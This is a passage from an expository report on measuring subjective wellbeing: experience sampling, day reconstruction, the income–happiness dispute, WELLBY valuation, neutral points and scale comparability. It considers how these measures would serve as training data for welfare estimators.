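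These results also concern parts of life, and there is no single act of leaving that researchers could use to check reports of satisfaction with life as a whole. Other people's opinions provide a check that doesn't depend on anyone's plans. *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being* cites a meta-analysis in which people's reports of their own wellbeing correlated at 0.42 on average with reports by others who knew them. The agreement is moderate, partly because noise in both sets of reports lowers the correlation. Acquaintances may also be judging from facts visible to anyone, such as whether the person has a job.

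### Lasting conditions and ordinary afternoons

Life satisfaction questions work best for conditions that last for months or years and that people are likely to think of when asked about their lives, such as unemployment, a bad marriage or chronic illness. They are much less informative about how people spend their time. In Krueger and Schkade's sample, life satisfaction correlated at only 0.31 with the balance of good and bad feelings over the previous day. Correcting for noise in both measures raises this to 0.50, so a good part of the difference between them is not due to noise.

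The Happier Lives Institute quotes a summary by Deaton and Stone in which people's reported feelings change over the week while their evaluations of life do not. Saturday is better than Monday for many people, but the difference has no visible effect on their life evaluations. The OECD intends answers to the life satisfaction question not to depend on how someone happens to feel that day.

In the catering example, life satisfaction ratings therefore can't measure the effect of the colleague's single lost evening. But if the system changed the rota so that she worked every Friday night for a year, her rating might well fall. A large survey of people with and without regular evening shifts could help to estimate by how much, provided the analysis adjusted for other differences in their lives.

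## Recording feelings during the day

A single lost evening may not affect a life satisfaction rating, but the colleague in the catering example could still say how she feels if asked halfway through it. Researchers collect such reports in two main ways. In experience sampling, they prompt people during the day to report how they feel, while in day reconstruction they ask people to go back through the day afterwards and recall how they felt.

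### Prompts at random moments

In the 1970s the psychologists Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi and Reed Larson gave teenagers pagers and had them fill in a short form each time the pager beeped. Phones now serve as both pager and form. Killingsworth and Gilbert (2010), in *A Wandering Mind Is an Unhappy Mind*, used an iPhone app to ask people how they were feeling, on a sliding scale from very bad (0) to very good (100). They also asked people what they were doing and whether they were thinking about something else.

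The moments have to be random, because people who chose when to report would probably pick quiet ones. *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (Killingsworth, 2021) describes how the app did this in later work. Participants said when they usually woke up and went to sleep and how many prompts they wanted, with three a day as the default. The program split the day into that many intervals and drew a new random time within each interval every day. After 50 reports, the prompts stopped for six months unless the participant asked for more. Random timing also means that a plain average of the answers estimates the average over time, because an activity that fills half of someone's waking day gets about half of the prompts.

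Many studies ask for more than this. Across the studies of children and teenagers reviewed in *Readdressing the Ongoing Challenge of Missing Data in Youth Ecological Momentary Assessment*, researchers sent an average of 4.9 prompts a day for 18 days, with about 19 questions per prompt.

People don't answer every prompt. The median participant in Killingsworth's study answered 72% of those that arrived between their first and last report. The meta-analysis *Compliance With Mobile Ecological Momentary Assessment of Self-Reported Health-Related Behaviors* found an average response rate of 81.9% across 68 adult datasets. Even at these rates, the answers will understate how often people feel bad if people skip prompts when they feel worst. Suppose someone is upset for 20% of the day and answers 80% of prompts when calm but only 40% when upset. She answers 72% of prompts overall, but reports being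 upset in only 11% of her answers.

Asking people about their feelings may also change those feelings. Researchers sent 151 students 30 or 60 questions three, six or nine times a day for two weeks. Over time, the students answered faster, their ratings varied less and they reported less positive feeling. In interviews they said they had become more aware of their emotions, though their ratings suggested they had become less aware. Few changed their behavior. Nobody knows how the students would have felt without the prompts, so the decline in positive feeling could have come from the questions, boredom with the questionnaire or the time of term.

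Killingsworth and Gilbert's results are a problem for anyone trying to predict feelings from descriptions. Among 2,250 adults, which of 22 activities a person was doing explained only 4.6% of the variation in their happiness from one moment to another, a correlation of about 0.21. Mind wandering explained 10.8%. People felt about 24 points worse when their minds had drifted to something unpleasant than when they were thinking about what they were doing. A fuller description than "doing housework" would help an estimator, but scenarios rarely include what the person is thinking about.

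### Reconstructing yesterday

Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues developed day reconstruction to get similar information with less disruption (*A Survey Method for Characterizing Daily Life Experience*, 2004). They tried it on a convenience sample of employed women in Texas and analyzed the answers of the 909 who had worked on the day they described.

Each woman first wrote a short diary of the previous day, treating it as a series of scenes in a film. She gave every episode a name, such as "at lunch with B", and noted roughly when it began and ended. The diary was only meant to revive her memory, and she could keep it. For each episode, she then reported what she was doing, where and with whom, and rated 12 feelings from 0 (not at all) to 6 (very much). The women listed 14.1 episodes on average, each about an hour long.

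The table gives their average ratings for some of the 16 activities. Positive feeling combines three of the ratings (happy, warm or friendly, enjoying myself) and negative feeling combines six, including frustrated, worried and angry.

| Activity | Positive | Negative | Difference | Hours per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socializing | 4.59 | 0.57 | 4.02 | 2.3 |
| Relaxing | 4.42 | 0.51 | 3.91 | 2.2 |
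| Watching TV | 4.19 | 0.58 | 3.61 | 2.2 |
| Housework | 3.73 | 0.77 | 2.96 | 1.1 |
| Taking care of children | 3.86 | 0.91 | 2.95 | 1.1 |
| Working | 3.62 | 0.97 | 2.65 | 6.9 |
| Commuting | 3.45 | 0.89 | 2.56 | 1.6 |

These figures give a first measured estimate of the colleague's lost evening. Relaxing scores 1.26 points higher than working on a difference scale from −6 to 6, which is about a tenth of the range. The original catering sum used a loss of two points on a scale from 0 to 10, or a fifth of the range, so it may have been twice as high as it should have been. But these figures are averages over ordinary working hours, and a late shift she didn't want could feel much worse.

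The low position of child care is surprising, because time with their children came top when earlier surveys asked people how much they enjoyed various activities in general. Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues think people answer a general question by stating a belief ("I enjoy my kids"), but recall how last night went when asked about a specific episode. Part of the contrast may come from the wording, since "taking care of" children suggests chores, and the women gave a somewhat higher positive rating, 4.04, to all the episodes in which they interacted with children. Still, a rater who reads a one-line scenario about an evening with the kids can rely only on the general belief.

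Shorter versions have made the method practical for large surveys. For the American Time Use Survey, the US government interviews people by telephone about what they did the previous day. In 2010 it also asked how they felt during three randomly chosen episodes. *Child Care Time, Parents' Well-Being, and Gender*, which used these data, gives the response rate as 57%. *Multi-Country Evaluation of Affective Experience* tested another short version on 47,222 adults in seven countries, including Ghana and Russia.

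### Do the two methods agree?

Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues call experience sampling the gold standard and judge day reconstruction by how well it reproduces its results. They compared the women's ratings with those from an earlier experience sampling study of people in stressful jobs in New York. The hourly averages moved closely together. In both groups, tiredness fell during the morning and rose again later. People would be unlikely to invent this pattern, since most expect to get steadily more tired.

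But two groups' average reports can match even if many individuals misremember their days. Lucas, Wallsworth and colleagues (2020), in *A Direct Comparison of the Day Reconstruction Method*, ran a stricter test in which the same people reported on the same moments using both methods. The methods agreed well on the average feeling in each kind of situation, but poorly on how one person's feelings differed from moment to moment. They also found preliminary evidence that expectations about a situation's pleasantness affect day reconstruction more than experience sampling.

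Errors of memory could explain why studies disagree about how people feel at work. According to the meta-analysis *Just how miserable is work?*, people in real-time studies reported slightly more positive feeling at work than outside it, once the analysis excluded outliers, while people in day reconstruction studies reported less. Someone who thinks of work as a chore may fill the gaps in her memory of yesterday with that belief. The two sets of studies also covered different people and jobs, so memory may not be the whole explanation. Either way, whether an estimator ranks an hour at the office above an hour at home could depend on which method produced its data.

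### Adding episodes up

Because episodes differ in length, a day's average has to weight each rating u by the time t that the episode took:

mean = (t₁u₁ + t₂u₂ + … + tₙuₙ) / (t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ)

Suppose the colleague rates 8 hours of work at 3.0, a 1-hour commute at 1.0 and 6 evening hours at 4.5. Her time-weighted mean is (24 + 1 + 27)/15, or 3.47. A plain average of the three ratings would be 2.83, because it counts the commute as heavily as the whole working day.

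Kahneman and Krueger's U-index uses the same episodes to measure the share of time a person spends in an unpleasant state. An episode is classed as unpleasant if its strongest feeling is negative. If only the commute counts as unpleasant, the colleague's U-index is 1/15, or 6.7%.

Now suppose the late job replaces four of her evening hours and she rates it 3.0, like the rest of her work. Her mean drops to 3.07. Her U-index stays at 6.7% if her strongest feeling during the job is still positive, but jumps to 33% if frustration slightly outweighs enjoyment. The index therefore misses a large loss that leaves the strongest feeling positive, and exaggerates a small one that makes it negative. However, it is less sensitive to scale use, the way a person translates a felt level into a number, because someone who gives high numbers to every feeling still has the same strongest feeling. The result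 also depends on which feelings the questionnaire lists. With six negative feelings and only three positive ones, as in the Texas study, a negative feeling has more chances to be the strongest.

The weighted mean needs the stronger assumptions described earlier for adding up moments, including that the steps of the scale are equal and that the order of moments makes no difference. It also uses one number for a whole episode, even if feelings changed during it, as in a two-hour dinner that ended in a quarrel.

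The zero also matters when waking hours change. If the colleague stays up an extra hour to watch a program she rates 2.0, her total rises from 52 to 54 but her mean falls from 3.47 to 3.38. The hour improved her day only if it was better for her than the sleep she lost. Her rating can't settle this, because the scale's zero means "not at all" happy, which may be well below neutral. Subtracting negative feeling from positive gives a more natural zero, but only if a point of worry cancels out a point of enjoyment.

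### Why not ask for a summary?

Asking people to rate the whole experience once, at the end, would be cheaper, but such ratings depend mainly on the worst and final moments and little on how long it lasted, as Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman found with the colonoscopy patients.

Suppose a patient rates her pain as 2, 5 and 8 in three successive minutes. The total is 15 and the average of the peak and the end is 8. If the procedure goes on for two more minutes, which she rates 3 and 1, the total rises to 19 but the average of the peak and the end falls to 4.5. She has suffered more but will probably remember the procedure as less bad. Redelmeier, Kahneman and Joel Katz later tested this in a randomized trial, in which doctors left the instrument resting in place for a short time at the end of some colonoscopies. Those patients remembered the procedure as less unpleasant, although the difference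 was modest.

It is less certain how special the peak and the end are. A 2022 meta-analysis by Balca Alaybek and colleagues found that the average of the two predicted people's summaries well, but so did the plain average of all the moments. These averages are hard to separate because an experience with a terrible peak and a bad end usually has a bad average overall. Duration made practically no difference to the summaries. An estimator trained on them could therefore get the intensity of an experience roughly right but be badly wrong about one that lasts ten times as long.

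Summaries of ordinary days do better, because days are all about the same length. Schneider, Junghaenel and colleagues (2020), in *Comparability of Emotion Dynamics Derived From Ecological Momentary Assessments*, studied 90 people aged 50 or over. Average levels of emotion from end-of-day diaries correlated at 0.95 or more with those from prompts during the day. Correlations were much lower, down to 0.17, for how long feelings carried over from one moment to the next. A nightly diary may be enough to show which people had a good month, but not which part of a particular day was bad.

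### A dispute about income

Even when researchers agree to measure feelings, the choice of response scale can change the result. The best-known example concerns money. *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being* (Kahneman and Deaton, 2010) analyzed more than 450,000 answers to the daily Gallup poll, which asked yes-or-no questions about the previous day, including whether people had felt a lot of happiness, enjoyment, worry or sadness.

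People's reported feelings improved with household income up to about $75,000 a year and then stopped improving. The share reporting positive feelings was only 0.35 percentage points higher among people with incomes above $120,000 than among those with incomes between $90,000 and $120,000, a difference that could be due to chance. But the richer group scored 0.23 rungs higher on the Cantril ladder. Kahneman and Deaton concluded that a high income buys satisfaction with life but not happiness.

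Killingsworth found no such plateau in 1.7 million phone reports from 33,391 employed Americans. Average feeling rose in a straight line with the logarithm of income, so the difference between people earning $20,000 and $60,000 was the same as between those earning $60,000 and $180,000. The slope was 0.109 up to $80,000 and 0.110 above it. He suspected that Gallup's questions couldn't record further improvement at higher incomes. Even among the poorest people, over 70% of answers to Gallup's questions about positive feelings were the best possible, compared with 5.5% of all answers on his sliding scale.

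For example, suppose people say they were happy yesterday if they felt better than 50 on a scale of 100. If a pay raise lifts one person from 55 to 60 and another from 80 to 85, both have better days, but both would still say they were happy, just as they would have before the raise.

Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalyzed the phone data together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) reports that the plateau exists only among the least happy 15 to 20% of people. For that group, feelings improved with income up to about $100,000 and hardly at all beyond it, perhaps because money doesn't relieve grief or depression. Among the happiest 30%, feelings rose faster above $100,000 than below it. Averaging these opposite patterns helped produce the straight line that Killingsworth had found. The Gallup questions had in effect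 measured unhappiness and couldn't distinguish degrees of happiness, much as a dementia test that nearly every healthy person passes can't rank healthy people by intelligence.

An estimator trained on the Gallup answers would have predicted that nobody gains from earning more than about $75,000. One trained on the phone data would predict that most people do, though not by much. Median happiness differed by only about five points out of 100 between households on $15,000 and those on $250,000. In Kahneman and Deaton's data, feelings differed more than three times as much between people with and without a headache as between people whose incomes differed roughly fourfold. The income figures compare richer and poorer people, so they don't establish what a raise would do for any one of them.

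The better scale hasn't settled whether income is related to daily feelings. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness* cites several analyses that found no relationship between income and daily happiness in the American Time Use Survey. In the Texas study, the logarithm of income correlated at only 0.05 with the balance of good and bad feelings. But *Economic development and emotional well-being* (2026) found a consistent link between national income and feelings across 33 European countries, and suggests that crude measures partly explain weaker past results. A noisy measure can hide a small effect, and Killingsworth had averaged about 50 reports per person, which reduces noise.

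### Episodes in place of invented scenarios

A rated episode is the closest thing in wellbeing research to the scenarios that raters rank. It describes a short stretch of one person's life, and the person who lived through it gives the rating. It also includes its duration, which the scenario datasets leave out. A day of 14 episodes gives 91 pairs, and one such day from each of 909 women would give about 83,000, compared with roughly 23,000 pairs in the ETHICS dataset. Since both ratings in a pair come from the same person, a habit of always picking high numbers doesn't distort the comparison.

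The pairs would be far less varied than that number suggests. The Texas women ticked activities on a list of 16 and didn't have to hand in their diaries, so a model would get much the same description for most of their episodes. Diaries in people's own words give a model more detail, and researchers are already trying to predict mood from them with some models. Collecting such data is also slow, since the Texas questionnaire took each woman 45 to 75 minutes.

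Rare events are a bigger problem. If an event lasts 20 minutes and happens to a person once a month, as a painful dental appointment might, three prompts in a 16-hour day have about a 4.5% chance of catching it when people answer 72% of them. A researcher would need to follow about 2,200 people for a month to collect 100 reports. Day reconstruction covers the whole of the previous day, so it would pick up the event if it happened then, but most people won't have had one that day. The people who take part may also be unusual. Killingsworth knew of no experience sampling study with a representative sample, although researchers have used short forms of day reconstruction with national samples.

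Ratings of episodes also barely reflect circumstances that people don't think about all day. In the Texas study, women under constant pressure to work quickly rated their enjoyment of work at 2.88 out of 6, against 3.96 for women under no such pressure. The risk of losing their job made a much smaller difference. Divorced women had slightly better feelings over the day than married women but were slightly less satisfied with their lives. Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues attribute this to attention, because a question about life as a whole reminds people that they are divorced or badly paid, while on an ordinary afternoon they are mostly thinking about something else. An estimator built from episode ratings would therefore treat constant time pressure at work as a serious harm and might barely register the risk of being laid off.

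## Turning answers into wellbeing-adjusted life years

A planner that has to choose between helping one person a lot and helping many people a little needs a way to add up effects of different sizes and lengths. Economists who work with life satisfaction use the WELLBY, or wellbeing-adjusted life year. One WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction on a 0-to-10 scale, for one person, for one year. Its counterpart in health economics is the QALY, or quality-adjusted life year, which combines the length of patients' lives with their state of health.

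### Adding up people and years

To find out how many WELLBYs an action produces, an analyst compares everyone's life satisfaction with and without it:

W = Σᵢ Σₜ δᵗ (LSᵢₜ − LS⁰ᵢₜ)

Here LSᵢₜ is the life satisfaction of person i in year t if the action goes ahead, and LS⁰ᵢₜ is what it would be otherwise. The factor δ is 1 if later years count as much as earlier ones, and slightly less than 1 if they count for less.

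With δ = 1, raising one person's life satisfaction by 0.4 points for two years is worth 0.8 WELLBYs. Raising the life satisfaction of 100 people by 0.01 points each for one year is worth 1.0, so the second action scores higher, although none of the 100 would notice the difference. People who find this absurd are objecting to adding up gains this way, and no survey can settle that dispute. Most surveys are also far too small to detect an effect of 0.01 points, so a figure like that will usually come from a model rather than a measurement.

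Duration matters as much as size. In an example from McGuire and colleagues, going from 3 to 5 for half a year is worth one WELLBY, and so is going from 3 to 4 for a whole year. They also estimated that StrongMinds, which offers group therapy for depression, produces 71.3 WELLBYs per $1,000, and that GiveDirectly, which gives poor households cash, produces 7.5. They pooled studies that had used different questionnaires, expressed every effect in standard deviations and counted one standard deviation as two points of life satisfaction. Some of those WELLBYs are therefore based on answers to questions other than the life satisfaction one. By November 2024 the Happier Lives Institute's estimate for StrongMinds had fallen to about 40, according to The Unjournal's *Linear WELLBYs for Comparing Interventions* (2026), a briefing written partly with AI tools.

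### A price in pounds

The UK government converts WELLBYs into money to compare them with the cost of a policy. The Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal* (2021) values one WELLBY at £13,000, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000, in 2019 prices. In one of its examples, moving from unemployment into work raises life satisfaction by 0.46 points, on top of the effect of the extra income. That 0.46-point gain is worth £5,980 a year.

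MacLennan and Stead (2021), in *Wellbeing discussion paper*, explain where these figures come from. The low figure starts from the government's value for a QALY, which was £60,000 in 2014 prices and £70,158 in 2019 prices. People without health problems have an average life satisfaction of about 8, and MacLennan and Stead assume that a life no better than death would score 1. A year of full health is then worth seven points, so each point is worth £70,158 divided by 7, or £10,023.

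The high figure is based on what people would pay for a one-point rise in life satisfaction. Suppose life satisfaction rises by β points for each one-unit rise in the natural logarithm of income, M. A small raise dM then adds β·dM/M points, so at that rate a full point costs M/β. The economist Daniel Fujiwara estimated β at 1.25 on a scale from 1 to 7, which MacLennan and Stead convert to 1.96 on the 0 to 10 scale. Dividing average earnings of £30,673 by 1.96 gives about £15,600, which they round up to £16,000. The recommended £13,000 is the midpoint of the rounded low and high figures.

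MacLennan and Stead's conversion between scales is debatable. They multiply by 11/7, the ratio of the numbers of possible answers. If the ends of the two scales mean the same thing, 10/6, the ratio of the numbers of steps between answers, is more appropriate, and the value falls to about £14,700.

A far bigger uncertainty is how much income affects life satisfaction. Studies of lottery winners suggest that β could be as low as 0.35. MacLennan and Stead describe values of 0.35 to 0.50 as the most robust estimate of income's long-run effect, but a β of 0.35 would put a WELLBY at around £80,000. They set that figure aside as implausible because it is more than the government pays for a year of healthy life. The £13,000 figure was therefore determined more by consistency with existing government values than by the evidence on income. This is reasonable for a finance ministry, which would waste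 money if two departments valued the same improvement differently, but it makes £13,000 a poor guide to what a point of life satisfaction is worth to the person who gains it.

The results can be odd, as in the catering example. If a point of momentary feeling equals a point of life satisfaction, the colleague's spoiled evening came to about 0.0009 points over a year, or about £12 at £13,000 per WELLBY. Four hours at £8.20, the minimum wage that the Treasury uses in its guidance, would pay £33, and plenty of people turn down work at that rate to keep an evening free. They may be bad at predicting how they will feel, or they may want things other than pleasant feelings from an evening. The two kinds of point may also differ in size, or the price may be too low.

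The same price applies to gains and losses, and to rich and poor people. If analysts applied the logarithmic formula in full, they would value a one-point loss at £20,360 and a one-point gain at £12,237, because an extra pound adds less to people's wellbeing the more money they have. The difference is small for effects below half a point, so MacLennan and Stead recommend the formula only as a check on larger ones. The OECD's *The WELLBY well-being valuation method in the United Kingdom* gives the same £13,000 figure and range. Anyone using the figure in 2026 has to adjust it for seven years of inflation and income growth. MacLennan and Stead also intend it to change whenever the government revises its value for a QALY.

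### Counting extra years of life

Everything so far concerns people who are alive whichever option the planner picks. If an action keeps someone alive, the analyst can't subtract their life satisfaction without the action, because they would have died. The analyst instead has to choose a neutral point, n, the score at which living is as good as not living. An extra year at life satisfaction LS is then worth LS − n WELLBYs. For people who are alive either way, n cancels out, because (LS − n) − (LS⁰ − n) = LS − LS⁰.

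Suppose a health service can either give one patient ten more years at a life satisfaction of 7, or offer therapy that raises 50 people's life satisfaction by half a point for two years. The therapy is worth 50 WELLBYs wherever the neutral point lies.

| Neutral point | Ten extra years at 7 | Ten extra years at 4 | Therapy for 50 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 40 | 50 |
| 2 | 50 | 20 | 50 |
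| 5 | 20 | −10 | 50 |

For the patient at 7, the rescue does more good than therapy if the neutral point is 0, the same amount if it is 2, and far less if it is 5. If the neutral point is 5, saving the life of a patient at 4 counts as a harm. Many people in poor countries give answers as low as 4, so a planner using that neutral point would treat their survival as a harm too.

McGuire and colleagues count a year at 7 as 7 WELLBYs, which puts the neutral point at 0, but they list its true position as an unsolved problem. There is little direct evidence. Tessa Peasgood and colleagues asked people in the UK what level of life satisfaction would leave them indifferent between living and dying. The result was around 2, but the sample was small and participants had trouble imagining the lowest scores. MacLennan and Stead chose 1 instead, partly because far more people give answers of 2 or below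 than take their own lives. This argument is weak, since someone whose life is going terribly may carry on for her children or because she expects things to improve. If MacLennan and Stead had used 2, their calculation from the QALY would have given £11,700 per WELLBY instead of £10,000.

The neutral point also differs from the zero that anchoring fixes, which means only that an event made no difference to someone's wellbeing. An estimator for a staffing system needs only that zero, but one that helps dispatch ambulances also needs the neutral point, because its decisions can affect who survives. The neutral point can't be inferred from effects on people who survive either way.

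### Are the steps the same size?

Adding up WELLBYs also assumes that a step from 2 to 3 is as large as a step from 8 to 9. If it isn't, comparing averages can rank groups wrongly. Suppose everyone in group A answers 5, while half of group B answer 2 and the other half answer 9. Group B has the higher mean, 5.5. But if true wellbeing is the square root of the answer, group A averages 2.24 and group B averages (1.41 + 3)/2, or 2.21. Group A now ranks higher, even though taking square roots keeps all the individuals in the same order.

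Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, argue that this is a problem for nearly all research on happiness. Economists often assume that true happiness h follows a bell curve in each group, with mean μ and variance σ². But the data would fit equally well if wellbeing were exp(ch) for some positive c, which keeps people in the same order and stretches the top of the scale. The mean of exp(ch) is exp(cμ + c²σ²/2), so it depends on how spread out a group is as well as on its average. If group 1 has the higher mean and group 2 the larger variance, group 2 overtakes it when

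c > 2(μ₁ − μ₂) / (σ₂² − σ₁²).

If group 1 has the higher mean and the larger variance, −exp(−ch) reverses the ranking in the same way by stretching the bottom of the scale. Only exactly equal variances rule out a reversal, and real groups never have them.

Bond and Lang re-examined well-known findings about happiness, including the effects of marriage, children and disability, as well as the dip in middle age. None held without an assumption about how happiness is distributed.

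The mathematics is correct, so the dispute is about which transformations are plausible. Suppose employed people are 0.4 units happier on average than unemployed people, with standard deviations of 1 for the employed and 1.2 for the unemployed. The unemployed come out ahead only if c exceeds 0.8/0.44, or about 1.8, and they do so because a few very happy people among them outweigh all the rest. Each unit up the scale would then be worth about six times as much as the unit below it (e^1.8 ≈ 6), which very few people would believe about their own answers.

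Bond and Lang also point out that each answer covers a range of feelings. A World Economic Forum article (2014) describes two groups, one of which gives higher answers but has a larger estimated variance. Its unhappiest members could be so much unhappier than the other group's that its estimated average falls below the other's. This is a serious problem for questions with only three answers, such as "very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy", but matters much less for questions with eleven. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, asked about life satisfaction on both a scale with separate steps and a continuous one, and the two gave almost the same results.

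### How far the scale has to bend

Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik replied to Bond and Lang in 2023 with a test for whether a particular result can be reversed by stretching the scale. At each step of the scale, an analyst compares the share of each group that answers above it. If one group is ahead at every step, no stretching can reverse the ranking. A reversal is possible if each group is ahead at some steps, because someone could claim that the steps where the lower-ranked group leads are larger than the others.

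In the example with groups A and B, group A leads by 50 percentage points on each of the three steps between 2 and 5, and group B leads by the same amount on each of the four steps between 5 and 9. With equal steps, B's mean is higher by 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 3 = 0.5 points. Group A has the higher mean if its three steps together are longer than B's four, as happens when each of A's steps is more than a third longer than each of B's.

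Kaiser and Lepinteur turned this into a measure, C, of how unequal a scale's steps have to be. C is the standard deviation of the steps between neighboring answers, divided by the largest value that standard deviation could have. It is 0 if all the steps are equal and 1 if a single step covers the whole scale. The square root has a C of about 0.25. The smallest departure from equal steps that puts group A level with group B has a C of only 0.04.

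To judge whether such figures are realistic, Kaiser and Lepinteur surveyed 1,127 people online in the UK and the US in April 2026. After a normal life satisfaction question, they showed people a line with a slider for each answer from 0 to 10. The sliders for 0 and 10 were fixed at the ends, and the others started in random positions. People moved these until the distances between the sliders matched what they had meant by the numbers. Among the 883 who passed the checks for attention and understanding, the average C was 0.174 (95% confidence interval 0.161 to 0.187). About 36% said they had wanted perfectly equal steps, and very few had a C above 0.5.

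Kaiser and Lepinteur also tried other methods, because people may not know what they meant by a 7 and arranging ten gaps takes some concentration. In one, people rated how tall they were from 0 to 10 and then gave their actual height, so the researchers could work out how many centimeters each step covered. This gave a C of about 0.14. The same method with weight gave 0.17 in one survey and 0.24 in another. The researchers also told a random half of people to treat the steps as equal and compared their answers with everyone else's, which gave 0.12. These methods rest on different assumptions, so their rough agreement is good evidence that most people depart only mildly from equal steps.

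A C of 0.04 is enough to overturn the imaginary comparison of groups A and B, and the average person's C is about 0.17, so the comparison is fragile. To find out how many published results are as fragile, Kaiser and Lepinteur recomputed 28,522 estimates from 73 papers in leading economics journals. For about 60% of them, some increasing transformation could reverse the sign. With C limited to between 0.15 and 0.20, the share fell to about 25%.

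Even 25% overstates the risk for someone building an estimator. More than 80% of the estimates were for background variables that the papers hadn't printed, and many of those were already close to zero. Of the effects that the papers discussed and that were statistically significant at the 5% level, hardly any could change sign within the plausible range. The search also looked for the most damaging bend of a given size, and real respondents may not bend the scale in that place. Results from natural experiments were harder to reverse. Other scales in economics are no safer. In the top five journals, 41% of estimates for wellbeing could be reversed by some transformation, compared with 58% for trust and 56% for attitudes to risk.

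Ratios between effects are much less secure, and a planner needs them whenever it trades one effect off against another. In nine studies that measured both, Kaiser and Lepinteur divided the effect of unemployment by the effect of one unit of log income. Across plausible transformations, the average ratio ranged from 2 to 5. The ratio varied less in Gallup data on 1.2 million Americans, where it was 1.65 with equal steps and between 1.49 and 1.91 with C up to 0.20. But because income enters as a logarithm, even this smaller range is wide in dollars. For someone on the median income of $54,000, making up for unemployment would take an extra $226,000 a year with equal steps, and anywhere from $186,000 to $312,000 with mildly unequal ones.

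### Whether two people's sevens mean the same

Even if the steps on each person's scale are equal, people may use the scale differently. The Unjournal's briefing describes this with the equation u = a + b·LS, where u is a person's true wellbeing, LS is their reported life satisfaction, and a and b can vary between people. Someone with a low a gives higher numbers than others for the same feeling. This doesn't affect measured changes, because a drops out. Someone with a high b reports her feelings within a narrow range of numbers, which does affect changes. If b is 0.5 for one person and 1.5 for another, the same reported rise of two points is a true rise of one point for the first and three for the second.

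In a randomized trial, the treated and untreated groups should contain similar mixtures of both types, so the trial can still show whether a treatment helps. But comparing effects from different populations can mislead a planner. If Ugandans and Britons have different average values of b, the planner could rank a therapy tested in Uganda and a job program tested in Britain in the wrong order, even if both trials were perfect.

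Some evidence suggests that groups do differ in how they report happiness. Bond and Lang jointly tested the assumptions that happiness follows a bell curve and that disabled and non-disabled people translate it into answers in the same way. The data showed that at least one of these assumptions is false, but the test can't identify which.

Vignettes are one way to correct for such differences. Researchers describe an imaginary person's life and ask everyone to rate it on the scale they use for their own. Suppose Anna rates a mediocre life at 4 and a good one at 8, while Ben rates the same two lives at 5 and 7. Two points on Ben's scale cover as much as four on Anna's, and the formula 2 × (Ben's answer) − 6 converts his answers into hers. A rise in Ben's own life satisfaction from 6 to 7 therefore equals a rise from 6 to 8 on Anna's scale. Viola Angelini and colleagues applied this method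 in 2014 to people aged 50 and over in ten European countries. They concluded that scale use explained a large part of the differences in life satisfaction between countries, and that correcting for it changed the countries' ranking.

This large correction depends on people judging the imaginary life by the same standard as their own, and on everyone imagining roughly the same life. A Dane and an Italian who read that someone "sees his family on weekends" may picture very different degrees of loneliness. The method would then treat a real difference of opinion about what makes a life good as a difference in scale use, and remove it.

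Daniel Benjamin and colleagues reduce this problem with calibration questions that have the same objective answer for everyone, such as how dark a shape on the screen is. If someone gives higher ratings than others to identical shapes, she probably gives higher ratings in general. They found substantial differences in scale use that were related to demographics, and correcting for them changed some standard results about wellbeing but not others. However, someone who avoids extreme numbers when rating shades of gray may not avoid them to the same degree when rating her marriage.

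Both corrections assume that a person's scale stays the same over time. Mark Fabian (2022) argues that it often doesn't. Suppose a woman rates her life at 7, then gets a better job and moves to a city she loves. She realizes that life can be much better than she had thought, so she raises the top of her scale and answers 7 again, even though she would say that her life has improved. This differs from adaptation, in which the good feeling itself fades. In either case, a welfare estimator trained on her answers would estimate that the job and the move did nothing for her, but this would be correct only with adaptation, once the feeling had faded.

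Randomization doesn't solve this problem, because the treatment can change how people use the scale. Therapy, for example, often encourages people to judge their lives by different standards. If it makes them less harsh on themselves, some of the measured improvement may reflect a change in how they use the scale, although being less harsh on oneself could also be a real improvement.

Michael Plant, who co-wrote *To WELLBY or not to WELLBY?*, has made the best-known case for taking the answers at face value. The Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* sets out two requirements for this: feelings must come in amounts, so that one pain can be twice as bad as another, and people's answers must reflect those amounts in the same way. Plant argues that people treat a survey as a cooperative conversation. Because they know the researcher wants to compare their answers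 with other people's, they look for the interpretation of the scale that others are most likely to choose. In his view, the natural interpretation has equal steps, and its ends are the best and worst levels that people really experience. Individual differences in how people use the scale then largely cancel out in averages.

The slider experiment supports Plant's claim about equal steps but doesn't test the claim about the ends of the scale, because Kaiser and Lepinteur fixed the ends for everyone. The wording of some questions counts against that second claim. The Cantril ladder, for example, asks about the best possible life "for you", which could be far better for a surgeon's daughter than for a refugee. Quirks in how people use the scale also cancel out only if they are unrelated to the groups that an analyst compares. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that background characteristics explained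 less than 6% of the variation in how unequal people's steps were. This is reassuring for comparisons within the UK and the US, but it is little evidence about where people put the ends of the scale or about comparisons between countries. McGuire and colleagues admit that there is little research on whether people's scales are comparable.

### WELLBYs as the unit of an estimator

An estimator that returns WELLBYs has several advantages over one trained only on pleasantness judgments. Its scores account for duration and have a fixed zero and unit. They can also be added across people, subject to the problems above, and checked against other researchers' surveys.

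But such an estimator also has the weaknesses of the life satisfaction question. It will barely register a spoiled evening, and it will favor people who use more of the scale. Suppose losing a job hurts two groups equally, but one group's answers fall from 8 to 5 and the other's from 7 to 6. The model will estimate that unemployment is three times as bad for the first group, and a planner using it would protect that group's jobs first. A developer who trained separate models for different countries or age groups could build in this error without noticing.

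Pairwise rankings avoid some of these difficulties. A rater who puts a sour apple above a sour detergent capsule doesn't need to use numbers, so it doesn't matter whether her 7 matches anyone else's or whether the steps on her scale are equal. But these difficulties return once a planner adds up scores estimated from the rankings. Suppose one option gives two people scores of 5 each, and another gives them 2 and 9. The second has the higher total, but taking the square root of every score would give the first the higher total without changing any ranking of scenarios. Bond and Lang's objection therefore applies to the scores of ranking-based estimators just as it does to survey answers.

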